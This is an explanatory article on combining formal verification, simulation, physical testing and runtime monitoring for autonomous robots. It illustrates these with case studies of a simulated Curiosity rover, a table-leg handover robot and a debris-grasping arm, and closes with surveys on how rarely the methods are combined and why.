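# Combining verification methods for autonomous systems, from specification to implementation

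## What are the main ways to verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in a changing environment with little or no human direction. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, domestic robots and planetary rovers. Verification means checking that such a system, or a model of it, meets an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Some verification methods are based on mathematical logic and are called formal methods; others are kinds of testing. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the formal methods that researchers had tried on robots and concluded that testing and simulation alone could neither ensure that such a machine is correct nor supply enough evidence to certify it. Proof alone is not enough either, because a robot's parts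 differ so much that a method that works well on one may not help with another.

### One rover, part by part

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* describes an inspection rover that Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, a team from NASA's Ames Research Center and two universities, designed as a test case rather than for an actual mission. The rover drives around a square indoor grid of known size, visits cells that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary.

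For perception, a Vision component detects obstacles and an Infrared component identifies the hot cells. Two agents make the decisions. The Goal Reasoning Agent selects the hottest unvisited cell as the next goal, or the charger if the battery is low. A Planner computes the available routes, and the Plan Reasoning Agent selects the shortest. For control, an Interface turns each move into hardware commands, and a Battery Monitor reports the charge.

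On research robots, these components usually exchange messages through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software layer in which every component runs as a separate program called a node. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes the three channels of the current version, ROS 2. A topic carries a stream of messages, a service pairs a request with a response, and an action handles a longer job, such as driving to a cell, with progress reports and the option to cancel.

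On a rover like this, Vision would normally be a learned component, usually a neural network trained on data. Programmers can write the rest by hand. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions, because people can inspect rules, and learning only for jobs such as classifying images, which nobody knows how to write down as rules.

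### Requirements, specifications and contracts

A requirement is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what the system must or must not do. Bourbouh and colleagues derived three requirements from two hazards, losing the rover and ending the inspection too early. The requirements are that the rover shall not run out of battery, shall not collide with an obstacle, and shall visit all reachable hot cells.

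A specification states a requirement in a language with exact mathematical meaning. For robots, that language is often temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G ("always") means that a condition holds at every moment, so the battery requirement becomes G(battery > 0). The operator F ("eventually") means that a condition holds at some moment, now or later, so the requirement to visit every reachable hot cell becomes F(visited(h)) for each such cell h. The two operators can be combined in one formula, such as G(recharge → F at_charger), which means that whenever the recharge flag is set, the rover eventually reaches the charger.

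The battery formula is a safety property (nothing bad ever happens), and the visiting formula is a liveness property (something good eventually happens). A rover that never leaves its charger satisfies the first two requirements, so the third is needed to make it move. A violation of the safety property can be observed at the moment the battery goes flat, but no finite period of observation can prove that the liveness property has been violated, because the rover might still make the visit later.

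Validation checks whether the specification fits what people need and how the world works. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's distinction, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" Suppose the rover's motors stall below 10 per cent charge. A rover correctly proven to keep its battery above zero could still strand itself, because the specification set the threshold too low.

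*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) identifies three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The property is hard to specify for learned perception, because nobody can write down in logic which arrangements of pixels amount to a person. The paper suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, which is easy to state and does not mention the network. The environment is also hard to model. Engineers can usually allow for an unknown environment by letting the modelled environment do more than the real one could, but for a car in rush-hour traffic this produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

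A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) write contracts as assumption(input) ⇒ F guarantee(output), meaning that if the assumption holds, the guarantee eventually holds. Their Plan Reasoning Agent assumes that every route it receives contains the goal, and guarantees that it chooses a shortest route from the set. The Planner must therefore guarantee what the agent assumes. This allows the two to be verified by different methods and the results to be connected.

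An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Proofs, test logs and analyses support narrow claims, which in turn support a main claim such as "the rover will not run flat". *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) includes the output of two verification tools in an assurance case for a robot that inspects nuclear sites.

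Every verification result depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold but has not been proved correct. It includes the verification tool itself, any translators, and usually the sensors. Luckcuck points out that a check on the rover's decisions assumes the sensor readings are right. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, uses the tool FRET to translate an English requirement into temporal logic. If that translation is wrong, the next tool will check the wrong formula.

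### Model checking

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed the method independently in the early 1980s. A state is a complete snapshot of the model, such as the rover's cell, heading and charge. Transitions lead from each state to its possible successors. The tool starts from the initial states and follows the transitions until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the run that led there, called a counterexample. According to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, some people use the method only for its counterexamples.

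Each component added to a system multiplies the number of possible states, a problem called state explosion. A system of n independent components with m states each can have mⁿ states. For example, a rover on a grid of 100 cells, with 4 possible headings and 11 battery levels, has 100 × 4 × 11 = 4,400 states. Adding a walking person, who may stand in any cell, raises the total to 440,000, and a second person raises it to 44 million. Clarke and colleagues estimated that listing states one by one might be adequate up to about a million, which on this grid allows for one person but not two. Computer memory has grown considerably since they wrote, but a third person brings the total to 4.4 billion and a fourth to 440 billion.

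Several techniques get round this problem, but each has a limitation. Symbolic model checking stores whole sets of states as compact logical formulas. It has handled examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later 10¹²⁰, but it works only when the states are regular enough to compress. Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, so it can miss longer ones. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 memory elements in which it found a 37-step violation in 69 seconds. Abstraction merges states. For example, dropping the rover's heading cuts 4,400 states to 1,100. If the merged model can do everything the original can, any "always" property that holds for the merged model also holds for the original. However, the merged rover can turn on the spot instantly, so some of the collisions the tool reports may be impossible for the real rover.

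*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) uses a careful model to check five robots with crossing routes on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Five robots can occupy 2,500 cells in roughly 10¹⁷ ways, but the checker explores only the states that the robots can reach in the given scenario. It visited 19,264 states in 496 milliseconds and found no violation. When all five robots had the same speed and waiting time, it found a collision after 6,816 states. Each result covers one choice of speeds and waiting times, so other choices need a new run.

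Trinh and colleagues first had to divide continuous motion into discrete steps. If a robot moves further than its own size in one step, two robots can pass through each other between steps without the checker detecting it. They therefore required cells narrower than the robot's length divided by √2. For a robot 0.4 metres long, the limit is about 0.28 metres, and they used 0.255. Finer cells would have enlarged the state space without further improving accuracy.

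Some checkers can verify hand-written decision-making more directly, by running on the program itself. Luckcuck describes a study in which researchers checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against formalised parts of the UK's Rules of the Air.

### Deductive verification

Deductive verification proves a property by logical inference, with the help of a proof tool, without visiting the system's states. Proofs usually use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

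The battery requirement is a good small example. Suppose one cell of travel uses one unit of charge. The rover sets out for a goal only if its charge b is greater than p + q, where p is the length of the route to the goal and q is the length of the route from there to the charger. (Bourbouh and colleagues gave their rover a similar rule, which raises a recharge flag when the charge will not cover both routes.) The invariant is that the charge always exceeds the distance to the charger. It holds at the charger, where the battery is full and the distance is zero. After k cells of the outward trip, the rover has b − k units left, which is more than (p − k) + q, the length of the route home through the goal. The shortest route home is no longer than this, so the invariant still holds. At the goal the charge still exceeds q, so the rover can either take on another goal that passes the test or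 drive home. Each cell of the drive home reduces both the charge and the distance by one, so the invariant holds there too and the charge never reaches zero.

The argument works for a grid of any size, and proofs of this kind can also cover systems with infinitely many states. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover will not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. The proof uses a logic that handles both continuous motion and discrete choices, and the proof tool carried out 85 per cent of the steps automatically. Bourbouh and colleagues saw this advantage of proof when their model checker timed out on some properties that they could prove in Event-B, a proof-based modelling method.

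Proving a property takes skill, mostly in finding the invariant. A failed proof is also much less informative than a counterexample, because the property may be false, the invariant may be too weak, or the tool may be unable to find a proof that exists. Even a successful proof guarantees the property only if its premises are true. If carpet doubles the energy needed to cross each cell, the proof above remains valid, but the rover stops in the middle of the room.

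### Reachability analysis of continuous motion

A real rover's position and speed change continuously, following equations that include unknown disturbances such as wheel slip. Reachability analysis computes the set of all states that such a system can reach from any allowed starting state under any allowed disturbance. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot enter one under those conditions.

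Suppose a rover is driving along a straight line towards a table leg at the 1.2-metre mark. Its bumper starts between 0 and 0.1 metres along the line, and its speed is between 0.4 and 0.5 metres per second. After t seconds the bumper is between 0.4t and 0.1 + 0.5t metres along, so over the first two seconds it can only be between 0 and 1.1 metres. This one interval rules out a collision during that time for all of the infinitely many combinations of starting point and speed.

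The exact set is rarely available when the model includes steering, friction and changes of driving mode. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) explain in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that for some quite simple systems that switch between modes, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given state is reachable. Tools therefore use simple shapes, such as ellipsoids or polytopes, to compute a larger set that is certain to contain the exact one, advancing it one short time step at a time. The rover is safe if this larger set misses the table leg, but if the set stretches to 1.25 metres, the result is inconclusive because the overlap may come from the enlargement alone.

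Engineers can also run the computation backwards. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that the forward set suits a check from a particular worst-case start. The backward set contains the states from which the robot could become unsafe, so it shows where the robot is safe in general. In either direction, the model has to include everything the physical machine does. Althoff and colleagues describe a way to check this, called reachset conformance, in which engineers record the real system and confirm that every recording falls inside the model's predicted sets. A recording outside those sets shows that the model is wrong, but passing the check doesn't guarantee that the model covers unrecorded behaviour.

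### Simulation and physical testing

Testing means running the system, or part of it, and observing what happens. A major advantage is that it works on the actual code. Farrell and colleagues observe that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction, so they do not automatically rank a proof above a test. Testing also requires no access to a component's internal workings, which matters for Vision.

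Simulation cannot cover every case. Trinh and colleagues ran their robots' ROS 2 code in simulation under the same settings they had given the model checker. The checker had found a collision in the scenario with identical speeds and waiting times, but three of the five simulated runs of that scenario finished without incident. If 40 per cent of runs end in a crash, an engineer who tries five will see no crash about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). A rarer fault can go undetected through thousands of runs.

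Simulation also leaves a reality gap, the difference between the simulated or modelled system and the physical system in its real surroundings. How much this matters depends on the fault. Luckcuck reports a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is encouraging for faults in software logic, but simulation can miss hardware problems. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation until tests on a physical rig exposed the limits of the hardware. Only physical tests avoid relying on a simulator, but they are slow to set up and can be dangerous with an untried robot.

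### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports when a specified property is broken. It receives events, such as messages between nodes, and compares them with the specification, either live or afterwards from a log. Because it observes the real system in its real surroundings, it can detect when an assumption made during design fails. Luckcuck gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose designers used a model checker to verify that it keeps a safe distance. On the road, a monitor checks that the surroundings still match the model, and if another vehicle is already too close, the car goes into a safe stop.

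Intervening in a running system, which researchers call runtime enforcement, is harder than only monitoring it. Paltrinieri and Ferrando built monitors for ROS 2 actions and tested them on a simulated robot with wheels and an arm, allowing it to drive only when the arm was in a safe position. A monitor can reject a forbidden goal before it reaches the component that would carry it out. Once that component has accepted the goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation, because blocking progress messages would only hide the robot's progress from the rest of the system without stopping the robot. Each check also adds a delay, because in this design the monitor holds every message until it receives a verdict.

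A monitor checks only the run it observes, so its verdict doesn't guarantee that the next run will be correct. It may also detect a problem too late. A monitor for battery > 0 raises its alarm only after the rover has lost power, so engineers would set a higher threshold to leave some margin. A monitor also can't check anything that is missing from the message stream. If Vision overlooks a chair, there is no message about the chair to check.

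### The methods against the rover's parts

In a small table for a rover with four nodes, Farrell and colleagues assigned formal methods only to the Planner and the Plan Reasoning Agent, testing and simulation to the hardware interface, and testing alone to Vision. The table below separates the formal methods from one another and adds monitoring and the messaging layer. Testing has an entry in every column but cannot establish a result for all cases in any of them. Each method that can establish a result in some column gives no usable answer in at least one other.

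| Method | Vision (learned) | Decision agents | Planner | Motion control | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | No exact specification to check | All reachable states, sometimes on the program itself | Small grids, before state explosion | Only after cutting motion into steps | Can show that message buffers never overflow |
| Deductive verification | No exact specification to prove | All cases, with expert effort | Grids of any size | All cases, if the equations of motion are right | Possible for a model of the message rules |
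| Reachability analysis | Narrow properties only, with tools made for neural networks | Poor fit: choices are discrete | Poor fit: choices are discrete | All trajectories, usually over a limited time | Does not apply |
| Simulation and physical testing | Sampled images | Sampled situations | Sampled maps | Sampled drives | Sampled message timings |
| Runtime monitoring | Rarely: no correct answer to compare with | Current run | Current run | Current run, as far as the sensors are right | Current run, with some delay |

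## What does it look like to use several methods on one robot?

Engineers combine methods in two ways, which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also distinguishes. They can divide the robot into components and use the method that suits each one, but they must then find a way to fit together results about different things. They can also cross-check, applying several methods to the same component or behaviour and comparing the results, which may conflict.

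Neither practice has a standard procedure. In *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) argued that robots need several formal methods at once, but they found only one-off examples of integrating them and no general framework. The three studies below are also one-off examples, but they report enough detail to show what each method contributed.

### Dividing the robot: a simulated Curiosity rover

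People on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, and each message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to arrive. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated Curiosity a program that makes these decisions on board, then verified four parts of the system. The rover starts at an origin and patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and it should not open its arm and mast in strong wind. The team assumed the battery never runs out.

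The decision-making program, or agent, is written in Gwendolen, a language for programming with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A software bridge passes the agent's commands to three pairs of ROS nodes, one each for the wheels, arm and mast. In each pair, a client node sends the command as a goal to a server node, which carries it out.

The team checked the agent with AJPF, a model checker that runs on the agent program itself. One of the properties was

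G(move_to_waypoint(A) → F believes(at(A)))

which means that whenever the agent executes the command to move to A, it eventually believes that it is at A. AJPF's property language covers only an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. It also has no variables, so the team wrote the formula out three times, once for each waypoint. The other tools in the study do not run on Gwendolen programs. Dafny and FDR4, described below, would have needed a rewritten version of the agent, and a runtime monitor sees only the messages that pass between nodes.

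For the agent's interface to its surroundings, the team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure, and an automatic prover tries to establish it for every possible input. The team modelled the agent's response to sensor readings and proved, among other things,

windspeed < 5 && radiation < 5 ==> e == Fine

so the procedure that assesses a waypoint reports "Fine" whenever both readings are below 5. They also proved that the rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready. AJPF could not express the wind condition, because it concerns a procedure's numerical inputs and output, not an agent's beliefs. FDR4 needs a finite model, so it could have checked only a limited list of wind speeds.

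The messages between clients and servers needed a different description. Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is a notation that describes each program by the sequences of events it can take part in, and FDR4 is a model checker for it. The team built a CSP model from the rover's ROS code and checked that a client that sends a goal eventually receives a result. For the arm, they wrote this as

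send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP

where a goal goes out, the arm's server executes it and the process ends. AJPF accepts only agent programs, and Cardoso and colleagues say that it would generally not work for message passing. Dafny suits a single program running from start to finish, whereas the possible errors here come from the order in which two programs exchange messages.

The running nodes were in C++ or Python, and the team did not consider it feasible to prove such code correct directly, so they used ROSMonitoring, which inserts monitors between nodes so that selected messages have to pass through them. Cardoso and colleagues describe one monitor that checked that the wind and radiation readings were never negative and that they obeyed the rule from the Dafny proof. The other three tools were used before the rover moved, so they could not check the readings that arrived during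 operation. The monitor's limit is "up to 4", while the limit in Dafny is "below 5". These are equivalent for whole numbers, but a reading of 4.5 would satisfy only the Dafny rule.

These limits apply to the tools used in the study. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that other tools could have done some of the same jobs.

They also acknowledge that they did not link the four results, which they leave to future work. For a trip to waypoint A, AJPF established that the agent eventually believes it has arrived, and FDR4 established that the wheels' client eventually receives a result. No proof connects that result to that belief, or either of them to the rover's actual position. If the wheels spun in sand while the server reported success, all four checks could still pass. Members of the same group later updated the study with contracts between nodes, using a rover in a nuclear store as their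 example. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022), which presents that work, still describes linking the outputs of several techniques as a challenge and does not attempt to formally link the contracts to every method.

The Curiosity paper reports no faults in the rover's software. It is good evidence that a small team can divide a robot's verification among four tools, but it provides little evidence of how many faults this would catch.

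### Cross-checking: a robot hands over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2020) applied three methods to one short behaviour. Their robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a table leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the leg and pulls gently. BERT 2 checks the person's gaze, the pressure on its fingers and the position of the person's hand, and it should let go only if all three are right. The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95 per cent for factory use, or 60 per cent for a research prototype.

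The team started with PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a property holds. They had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so they assumed each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. PRISM gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent, which met both versions of the requirement.

They then ran the robot's real control code in a simulator, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The leg sometimes fell out of the robot's hand, a failure that the PRISM model did not include. The simulator's automatic check also needed correcting. It originally started only after the sensors indicated that all was well, so it would have ignored a leg dropped before then.

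To settle the disagreement about dropped legs, the team had the physical robot grasp and carry an object 100 times. It dropped the object 3 times, so the PRISM model had underestimated the drop rate and the simulator had overestimated it. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. In seven of the failures the pressure sensing failed to detect a gentle pull, in three the robot misjudged the hand's position, and in two it dropped the leg.

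The team used these figures to correct the simulator. They entered more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, made the tracking system occasionally lose the leg, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. In a new set of 500 simulations, 439 handovers (87.8 per cent) succeeded. One run ended in a crash because the motion planner did not respond in time and the control program had no instructions for that case. If the crash happens once in 500 handovers, there is about an 82 per cent chance that it will not occur in 100 physical trials (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The load on the computer running the simulation may have caused the crash, but the team could not rule out the same crash on the real robot.

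Correcting the PRISM model took longer. The team replaced the assumed sensor error rates with the measured ones, and the answer was still almost 100 per cent. The measured rates were failures per handover, but the model applied them to each sensor reading and let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds. A sensor that misses 7 per cent of readings will almost certainly get one right within a few attempts. The team therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and then added the dropped legs and the crash. The results can be reproduced by multiplication:

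- Pressure and location sensing both work: 0.929 × 0.969 ≈ 0.900
- The robot also keeps hold of the leg: 0.900 × 0.98 ≈ 0.882
- The control program also does not crash: 0.882 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The final success rates were 88.0 per cent from PRISM, 87.8 per cent from simulation and 88 per cent from the experiments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first two figures are not independent measurements. The team had tuned the simulator to match the volunteers' results, and the PRISM figure is largely the volunteers' failure rates multiplied together. A sample of 100 is also too small for such precision, since 88 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 80 to 93 per cent. That range still shows that the robot meets the 60 per cent requirement and fails the 95 per cent one. Webster and colleagues accept that the experiments alone would have given a similar success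 rate.

Comparing the methods on the other requirements was more informative. In the table below, each fraction shows how many runs passed out of those that gave a verdict. (The table omits one requirement, a time limit on the robot's decision.)

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover if the person is not ready | Always holds | 53/53 | Never arose |
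| Handover if the person is ready | 88.0% | 446/446 | 88/98 |
| Robot releases the leg, decides not to, or times out | 99.8% | 499/500 | 93/93 |
| Hand does not close when the person is too near | Not modelled | 500/500 | 25/25 |
| Robot starts at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437/500 | 78/98 |
| Hand moves slowly within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never arose | 90/90 |

Each method left at least one requirement unchecked. Every volunteer was ready for every handover, so the experiments never tested what the robot does when someone is not ready. The simulated person and robot never came within 10 centimetres of each other, so the simulation never tested the rule about slow movement. The PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, because adding them would have enlarged its state space.

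The results in the second row differ because a requirement was mistranslated. The simulator checked that "the sensors report that the person is ready" instead of "the person is ready". A sensor error can never break that version of the requirement, which is why the simulation recorded no failures and the experiments recorded ten. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists how engineers can be sure that two techniques are verifying the same property as an open question. Here a person noticed the mistake because the numbers differed, but with more reliable sensors the numbers might have matched and the mistake could have gone unnoticed.

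### Doing both: grasping a spent rocket motor

The third robot is the debris-catching arm mentioned earlier. It has to find a good place to grip the nozzle of a spent rocket motor, take hold of it and pull it closer. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) divided most of the work between proof and monitoring, but applied both to one of the components. Development was almost complete when verification began, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which looks back on this and other case studies.

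The team first modeled the hardware and software in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a notation for a system's components and the data that flows between them. The existing program cleaned up the camera's image and chose the grip in a single block of code. The team split that block in two so they could state requirements for each part and monitor what passed between them.

They then wrote 20 requirements in English and restated them in FRET's restricted language. They proved five of these with Dafny, all about cleaning the image and choosing the grip. They checked eight with ROSMonitoring, using logs recorded while the arm was working. Both groups included the requirement that the cleaned image contain at least one point and no more points than the original.

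The two methods also share a requirement. The Dafny proof assumes that the camera's image is not empty (`0 < p.Length`). Dafny cannot prove this because it depends on a physical camera, so a monitor checks it in the logs. The Curiosity team had used a monitor in the same way for wind and radiation, but here the proof's assumption and the monitor's rule both came from a single numbered requirement in FRET, which makes them easier to keep consistent. The Dafny condition still had to be written by hand.

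The proof applies to a Dafny translation of the program. The real software is in Python and relies on library functions that Dafny does not have, so the team wrote simplified substitutes. One substitute removes points that are too far away. To prove that it never returned an empty image, they had to add a rule that it returns the original image if it would otherwise remove every point. That rule is in the Dafny model, and the proof does not show that the Python library behaves the same way. The monitor on the cleaned image does check the real output, but only for the runs in the logs.

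The team neither proved three of the requirements nor wrote monitors for them. They met the first by placing the camera half a metre from the target. They met the second, that the target be motionless before contact, by not setting it in motion. They checked the third, that the arm follow its planned path to the grip, by watching the arm. Farrell and colleagues note that a deployed system would need a way to tell whether the target was still.

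To test the monitors, the team reduced the gripping force from 180 newtons to 40, and the target slipped out of the gripper during the pull. The monitors for gripping force and pulling distance both reported violations about 134 seconds after the software first detected the grasp. The test used a single fault, chosen by people who knew what the monitors checked. Because the monitors read logs afterwards, they could not have stopped the slip.

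The monitors also found two unplanned problems. The simulated arm met the requirements for a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres and a gripping force of 180 newtons, but the physical arm met neither. A safety mode on the physical arm kept its pull too short. The required gripping force was the gripper's maximum, which the hardware could not always reach.

The team changed the requirements instead of the robot, setting the pulling range to 0.2–0.5 metres and the force range to 100–180 newtons. They chose the force range by experiment and based the pulling range on similar real cases. The physical arm then passed, but this is weaker evidence than passing the original requirements, because the new ones were adjusted to fit the machine. Monitoring for 100 newtons also cannot establish whether that force would hold a real rocket motor in orbit, which is a question of validation.

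### What the combinations found, and what nobody measured

Some of these discoveries depended on a particular method. The crash in the handover program appeared only in simulation, and the sensors' failure to detect gentle pulls appeared only in tests with real people. Only PRISM examined every path through its model for a person who was not ready. Proof can also extend a model checker's result. For Bourbouh and colleagues' inspection rover, the model checker could verify the planner only on grids of up to 4 by 4 cells. The Event-B proof covered a grid of any size, but for a simplified planner.

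It is harder to show that the whole combination was necessary. In the handover study, experiments alone would have revealed the low success rate and the excessive starting speed. In the debris study, logging force and distance on the physical arm would have revealed both faulty requirements without a Dafny proof. Running real control code or hardware exposed most of the faults in these two studies, so they are stronger evidence for adding realistic tests to formal models than for adding one formal method to another.

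None of the three studies reports how many hours of work each method took. Webster and colleagues do report computing times, with a simulation taking 69.3 seconds on average and PRISM needing at most about two minutes to build the final model and check a property. They concede that using several methods means more modelling work, and argue that starting with the less demanding methods saves effort on the more demanding ones, but they don't quantify the saving.

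None of the studies compared its combination of methods with the best single method given the same amount of time. The handover team might have found more faults if they had spent their PRISM modelling time running more simulations, since one laptop could run about 1,200 a day.

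## How rare are combinations, and why?

The best available count comes from Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a survey of papers from 2007 to 2024. Of the 181 papers they kept, 136 (75 per cent) used a single formal approach and 31 (17 per cent) combined several. They do not explain how they classed the other 14. Model checking appeared in 130 papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving, a form of deductive verification, in 18. In their 2019 survey, Luckcuck and colleagues found combinations in 8 of 63 papers (13 per cent).

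### What the counts can and cannot show

Azaiez and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar for papers that mentioned a formal method, some form of autonomy, and a robot, vehicle or similar system. The search returned 20,764 results, including 919 duplicates. They kept only papers with all three kinds of term in the title, abstract and keywords, which left 428. They then read the abstracts, followed by the full papers, and kept 181. Robots had to be able to move through their environment. Applied strictly, this criterion would exclude the robot that hands over table legs.

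The apparent rise from 13 to 17 per cent is weak evidence of a trend. Three more combinations among the earlier survey's 63 papers would have erased the rise. The two surveys also overlap in the years they cover and define combinations differently. Luckcuck and colleagues included formal methods paired with informal design notations, while Azaiez and colleagues counted only mixtures of formal approaches. The earlier survey also left out toolsets that offer several techniques, because their users generally apply only one. Azaiez and colleagues warn that comparing the two surveys is not straightforward.

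The 17 per cent figure could be too low. The search included terms for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, but none for combining them. It also left out Springer's database, which holds the Integrated Formal Methods conference proceedings. Papers from that conference could be found only through Google Scholar, where the export tool stopped at 999 results.

However, 17 per cent is probably too high as a measure of how often verification methods are linked, because it includes papers that applied different methods to separate components or at separate stages of development. The Curiosity study would be counted, although its team never linked the four results.

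The count also gives little information about testing, because it excludes simulation and experiments. The table-leg study, for example, used both but counts as using a single formal approach.

Industrial practice is also largely missing from both counts. Experts who answered *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) remarked that secretive companies do not publish their successes, and that a successful formal tool is usually called something else. A company could therefore combine several methods routinely without being included in either count.

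One survey of developers suggests that many projects had no formal method to combine. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, report answers from 110 people, 34 of whom said how they verified their autonomous components. The most common methods were simulation-based testing (20 per cent), unit and integration testing (19 per cent) and manual reviews (18 per cent). Automated analysis of models came last, with 3 per cent. The answers date from April to June 2019, before learned components became common. Only 12 per cent of the respondents' autonomous components used machine learning, and 40 per cent of respondents worked in the space industry.

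### What practitioners say gets in the way

Three other surveys asked people what prevents wider use of formal methods. None asked specifically about combining methods, so their evidence is indirect, but anything that makes one tool hard to adopt also makes it harder to add a second.

The oldest of the three studies, an American aerospace report titled *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013), describes interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, chosen for their known interest or experience in formal methods. In 2020, Garavel and colleagues invited 170 prominent experts to complete a questionnaire, and 130 did. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions and analysed 29 of the interviews. All three samples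 lean towards people who already favour formal methods.

| Obstacle | 2013: 31 interviewees | 2020: 130 experts | 2025: 29 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 6 saw a need for more experts | 71.5% said engineers lack training | 19 said the work demands great expertise |
| Tool quality | 5 found tools hard to use | 66.9% said academic tools are limited and not professionally maintained | 13 found tools immature |
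| Connections | 4 said formal tools are not integrated with each other | 66.9% said methods do not fit the industrial design process | 8 had trouble connecting verified and unverified code |
| Value for money | 7 said decision makers see no advantage over testing | 26.9% said methods are too costly for the value people perceive | 10 raised doubts about costs and benefits |
| Certification | 4 said there is no credit for formal methods | 46.9% said methods do not fit standard certification | Not asked |

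The numbers in different columns are not directly comparable, because the 2020 experts could tick up to 12 items on a list, while the interviewees had to raise a point themselves. The wording also differs, especially in the row on connections.

Even so, the recent interviews largely agree with the older surveys about expertise, tools and cost. Proof maintenance, the work of repairing proofs after the software changes, is more prominent in the interviews. Of the 29 interviewees, 12 mentioned it, whereas the 2013 survey does not list it among the common barriers.

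### Technical causes

The deepest technical problem is that tools can use the same word, such as "time", for different things. Suppose a model checker shows that the rover's agent always orders a stop one step after Vision reports an obstacle. A separate reachability analysis shows that the rover stops short of the obstacle if it starts braking within 0.2 seconds of the report. Together these results do not rule out a collision, even if both are correct, because a step in the checker's model is only a change of state, with no fixed duration. The rover is safe if the step takes 0.1 seconds on the real computer and the brakes respond at once, but if the step takes 2 seconds, a rover travelling at 0.5 metres per second covers a metre before it brakes.

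Tools also describe a system's state differently. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) contrasts state-based notations with event-based ones. A state-based model of the rover might contain a variable for the battery's charge and rules for changing it. CSP, used in the Curiosity study, is event-based, so the rule "the charge stays above 20 per cent" cannot be stated directly until someone adds an event that reports the charge.

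Communication causes a similar problem. In CSP, sending and receiving a message are one instantaneous event, which occurs only when both sides are ready. On a ROS topic, a message waits in a buffer, and a full buffer can discard it. A CSP model with no buffer therefore cannot lose a stop command, even if the real robot can. To apply a result about the model to the robot, engineers would have to model the buffer or prove that it never fills up.

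Researchers have worked on these mismatches since the 1990s and have found logical remedies for some of them. Gleirscher and colleagues describe Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework that can relate state-based and event-based notations. But models of robots must also represent continuous motion, probability and real time, and no agreed method covered them all.

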